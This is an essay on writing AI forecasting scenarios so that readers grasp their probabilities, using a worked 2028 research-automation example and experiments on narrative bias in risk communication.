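A writer whose forecast is spread over decades can still write a scenario set in 2028, as long as readers can see how much of the forecast it covers. In an invented example, the main event is the automation of AI research, which here means that at least one company could dismiss all its human researchers without its research slowing down.

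### From four paths to one story

The writer begins with a table instead of a plot.

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. AI research becomes automated by the end of 2028, and no government slows it down | 20% |
| 2. The same, but a government slows it down | 10% |
| 3. Automation comes between 2029 and 2032 | 30% |
| 4. Automation comes later or never | 40% |

No future can follow two of these paths if the writer defines a slowdown, for example as a government order, issued within a year of automation, that halts a leading company's largest training run for at least three months. The fourth path covers everything the first three leave out, including events nobody has thought of, so the table doesn't need another branch for other outcomes. It is also the most probable of the four and has the least plot.

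The writer chooses the first path for the story and adds three details.

| Claim | Probability, given the lines above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| The future follows path 1 | 20% | 20% |
| The first company to automate research is at least three months ahead of its rivals | 50% | 10% |
| It keeps this secret for at least three months | 60% | 6% |
| The public finds out through a leak | 40% | 2.4% |

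0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.024

The storyline's probability has fallen to 2.4%, but the path's is still 20%. The other 17.6 points cover futures in which automation comes just as early but, for example, a rival is close behind or the company announces its success the same day. A same-day announcement would rule out the storyline but not the path.

Readers need both numbers, and three sentences at the top of the story can give them:

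> This story follows one of four paths we consider possible. We think there is a 20% chance that AI research becomes automated by the end of 2028 and no government slows it down. We give the particular events in the story only about a 2% chance, and we chose them to show how such a future could unfold.

### Do readers use the number?

In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, the psychologist Dieckmann (2007) studied forecasts that combine a probability with a story. In one experiment, 305 people in Oregon read a report about a possible terrorist attack on Washington and rated the risk from 0 to 10. Depending on the version, the report put the chance of an attack at about 5% or about 20%, in words or in figures. Some participants saw only this summary, while others also read a narrative of the evidence.

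Without the narrative, the average risk rating was 4.1 for the attack with a 5% probability and 5.0 for the one with a 20% probability. With the narrative, the ratings were 5.0 and 5.3. The 5% threat with a narrative therefore seemed about as risky as the 20% threat without one.

People who read the narrative made better use of percentages than of words when rating the risk. Those who saw "20%" rated it 1.2 points higher than those who saw "5%", but those who saw "fairly unlikely" rated it 0.6 points lower than those who saw "highly unlikely", when their rating should have been higher. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, but *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) also reports that readers of a narrative used percentages better than words or frequencies such as "20 out of 100".

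In Dieckmann's next experiment, 87 people, mostly graduate and law students, estimated probabilities directly. Each read four reports of possible attacks, all with narratives. One report had no numbers, and the other three gave the chance of an attack as 1%, 5% and 10%. The typical estimate for the report without numbers was 25%. The table shows the typical estimates for the other reports, using an average that gives little weight to extreme answers.

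| Probability in the report | Worded as "the probability is" | Worded as "we are x% sure" | Best estimate with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3% | 22% |
| 5% | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 24% |

A single number brought most readers close to the forecaster's view. A number with a range worked much less well, although the difference in how closely readers followed the two formats fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Some readers ignored the numbers altogether, so the mean estimates hardly moved, from 28% without a number to between 22% and 26% with one. Only 39% of participants gave estimates that rose consistently with the stated probabilities.

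People's ratings of how credible and coherent the narrative was predicted their estimates about twice as strongly as the stated probability did. But they gave those ratings afterwards, so some may have called a story coherent because they already thought the attack likely. Only the reports with probabilities described the possible damage, so the probabilities may not fully explain the lower estimates.

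Dieckmann and colleagues found that readers who were less comfortable with numbers relied more on the narrative. That should worry anyone writing for millions of people, since even the graduate students were inconsistent.

Figures convey probability more clearly than words such as "likely". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read an invented intelligence assessment. Their interpretations matched the intended meaning more closely when the assessment gave numerical ranges, alone or beside the words, than when it gave only words. In a story, a single figure may work better than a range. A scenario writer could put "20%" at the top and explain in a note that the range is perhaps 10% to 35%.

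Even a reader who remembers the number may not act on it. In *The narrative bias revisited*, stories had their strongest effect on non-numerical ratings of risk, which also best predicted what people intended to do. People's probability estimates mainly followed the statistics. Someone could finish the 2028 story, correctly report its 20% chance, and still feel and behave as if it were nearly certain.

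The texts in these experiments were all short. A reader of a long scenario might see the probability once and then spend an hour reading the plot, so it makes sense to repeat the number at the end, although none of the experiments tested this.

### Choices to make before the first chapter

The writer should date and save the table of paths before starting the prose, because people who explain how something could happen tend to find it more likely afterwards. Suppose the table gives the first path 20%, but after three months of writing it feels like 35%. If the writer can name something they learned about AI in that time, they should revise the table and publish both versions. If they can name only events from the plot, they should keep the 20%.

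Raising the probability to 35% also means taking 15 points from the other paths. A writer who can't say which of them has become less likely has probably been swayed by the story, and rescaling the probabilities would only hide this. Saving the table doesn't make the story any worse. Experiments support the reason for saving it, but there seems to be no direct test of whether doing so works for scenario writers.

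A title needs as much care, since it may be all that most people see. A range of dates would make it harder to mistake the most likely year for a deadline, but in the example, "AI 2028–2032" would mislead by leaving out the 40% chance that automation comes later or never. It is also less memorable than a single year. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to build smarter-than-human AI "within the next 1 to 10 years", but it gave *AI 2040* a single timeline because a concrete scenario needs one.

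A title such as "A 20% Future" might work better, because any headline that repeated it would also give the probability. Nobody has compared such titles. The evidence that titles matter comes mostly from the reception of *AI 2027*, which is a single case and could have had several other causes.

A chart can show probabilities that don't fit in a title. The AI Futures Project website plots its team members' probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering, and a bracket marks the timelines of the plans in *AI 2040*. Visitors can see how much of each curve lies outside the bracket, but readers who don't visit the site will miss this.

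The writer also has to decide how much space each path gets. Giving all four similar space would help readers picture each of them, not just the first. But equal lengths might suggest equal probabilities, which would put automation by 2028 at 50% instead of the writer's 30%. Making length proportional to probability would avoid this, but the path with the fewest events would get the most space.

There is less reason to make scenarios equally long than there seems to be. In the fault-tree experiments, adding detail to a branch without splitting it had only small effects, and in the baseball experiment the plausibility of the second outcome mattered more. A plausible one-page scenario about automation in 2040 may therefore be more useful than an unconvincing twenty-page one.

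Different people could also write the different paths. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) set out to collect concrete stories to fill out the range of possible futures and reduce bias in thinking about them. This spreads the work but requires enough good writers, which the *AI 2027* team's contest mostly failed to find.

### Marking what the writer made up

Kokotajlo wrote at the start of *What 2026 looks like* that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted. A mark beside each invention would have helped readers identify them. *AI 2027* does this once, in a bracketed note explaining that its leading company is fictional to avoid singling out a real one. It has no such note for the two years between superintelligence and human extinction in the race ending, though Lifland told AXRP that the team didn't feel strongly about that number and hadn't thought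 much about the exact timing.

Writers could use a small symbol to mark a detail as a placeholder, meaning that they needed something there and would accept many alternatives. This would keep critics from disputing a claim nobody was making. It would also change which probability applies to the story's claim. If the leak in the example is a placeholder, the claim covers only what is above it in the table, and its probability is 6% instead of 2.4%.

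Too many symbols would make the story tiresome to read, and a writer could use them to escape blame by marking every risky prediction. The writer should therefore add them before publication and leave them in place. The symbols probably would not change a reader's first impression, because a marked detail still makes the story more coherent, and coherence was associated with higher probability estimates in Dieckmann's experiment. They may be more useful to people who argue about a scenario than to those who read it once.

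### Dice and near misses

A writer who rolls dice for shocks, so that the story isn't too quiet, must keep the shocks and the path consistent. If the dice produce a war that cuts off chip supplies for two years, automation by 2028 becomes very unlikely, and the story probably belongs to path 3 or 4. The writer can move the story to that path, or draw only from shocks that could occur on path 1, using their probabilities on that path.

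A shock also makes the storyline less probable. A shock with a 5% chance would lower the storyline's probability from 2.4% to about 0.1%, while path 1 would stay at 20%. Some readers will find the shock arbitrary. The argument for using dice is based on arithmetic, and nobody knows how readers would react.

Where a scenario forks, the writer can narrate a near miss to keep the chosen path from seeming inevitable. This applies sideshadowing to the future. In the example, early automation has a 30% probability and leads to a slowdown in 10 of those 30 points, so a government that reaches this fork orders a slowdown about one time in three. That is likely enough to justify a scene in which the order fails by a single vote. The same scene would be misleading if the order had a 1% chance.

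Near misses, in which another outcome almost happens, slow the plot down and can make that outcome seem too likely, as happened when experts imagined more violent endings to the Cuban missile crisis. The outcome's estimated probability therefore belongs beside the scene. Literary scholars have made a good case for the technique, but their arguments don't show how it affects readers' probability estimates.

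### Signposts

A signpost is an early event that would favour one path over another. It prevents a story from keeping its original probability in readers' minds long after the world has changed. Suppose the writer names this one: by the end of 2027, an outside evaluator confirms that AI runs most of a leading company's experiments from start to finish. The writer gives it an 80% chance on paths 1 and 2, 30% on path 3 and 10% on path 4. Its overall probability is:

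0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 37%

If the signpost appears, path 1 accounts for 16 of those 37 points, so its probability rises from 20% to 43%.

| Path | At publication | If the signpost appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2028, no slowdown | 20% | 43% | 6% |
| 2. By 2028, slowdown | 10% | 22% | 3% |
| 3. 2029 to 2032 | 30% | 24% | 33% |
| 4. Later or never | 40% | 11% | 57% |

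(The last column adds up to 99% because of rounding.) The signpost leaves the odds between paths 1 and 2 at two to one. To tell those paths apart, readers would need another signpost, such as a law that lets a government halt a training run.

Participants in the workshop described in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* wrote five-stage scenarios that ended in superintelligence. In groups of three, they then discussed what their own median date would be if they had watched someone else's scenario come true up to a given stage. A published scenario could give these median dates at the end of each chapter.

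Conditional trees have been tested as a way to choose informative signposts, but the test involved forecasters, and ordinary readers may never come back to check the signposts. Listing them in a table at the end disrupts the story very little. The writer's percentages could also be wrong, and readers who rely on them would then be misled.

### A finished passage

The story might reach its fork like this, with the three introductory sentences already at the top of the page:

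> For fourteen weeks Larkfield† had told nobody outside the government that its researchers had run out of work. On Tuesday the president's advisers rejected, by one vote, an order to halt the company's next training run. (We think a government at this point would order a slowdown about one time in three. Path 2 follows that future.) On Friday an engineer sent the minutes to a newspaper†, and by the weekend everybody knew.
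>
> † These details are placeholders. The company could have another name, and the news could come out another way.

The bracketed text interrupts the scene at its most dramatic moment. Moving it to the margin would help the story, but more readers might skip it.

### Would anyone still read it?

Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people find it more compelling to read to the end. The response to *AI 2027* was larger than he expected, at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. A version with four complete paths, dice and frequent symbols might have conveyed the uncertainty more accurately but attracted far fewer readers.

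That is a good reason to use some of these devices sparingly, but a weaker argument against stating probabilities. In Dieckmann's research, people considered forecasts with numerical estimates more useful than those with only a narrative, and forecasts with a narrative more useful than those without one. This suggests that a forecast can include both, at least in a short report.

Vague caveats may do more harm than precise ones. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, mentioning uncertainty without giving figures consistently made information seem less trustworthy, and did so more than giving a numerical range. The effect on trust in the source appeared in only one of two studies. In an experiment with more than 1,100 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, participants perceived a figure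 as more uncertain when the text expressed uncertainty, whether in words or numbers.

Both papers are about statistics, so they may not apply to stories. If they do, the remark in *AI 2027* that it depicts "one of many possible futures" is the less useful kind of caveat, because it expresses uncertainty without indicating whether the story's probability is 50% or 0.5%.

Some of a scenario's effect on readers may also come from their thinking it more likely than its writers do. Clear probabilities would remove that part of the effect, as they should. The scenario could still affect readers considerably. *The narrative bias revisited* found that stories affected people's sense of risk even when their probability estimates mostly followed the statistics. A 20% chance that AI research becomes automated by 2028 with no government slowing it down is also alarming without exaggeration.

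A writer who doesn't have time to write four full stories could write the first in full, give each of the others a page, and keep the table, the three sentences and the signposts. Equal length is the easiest device to give up because it takes the most work and has the least evidence behind it.
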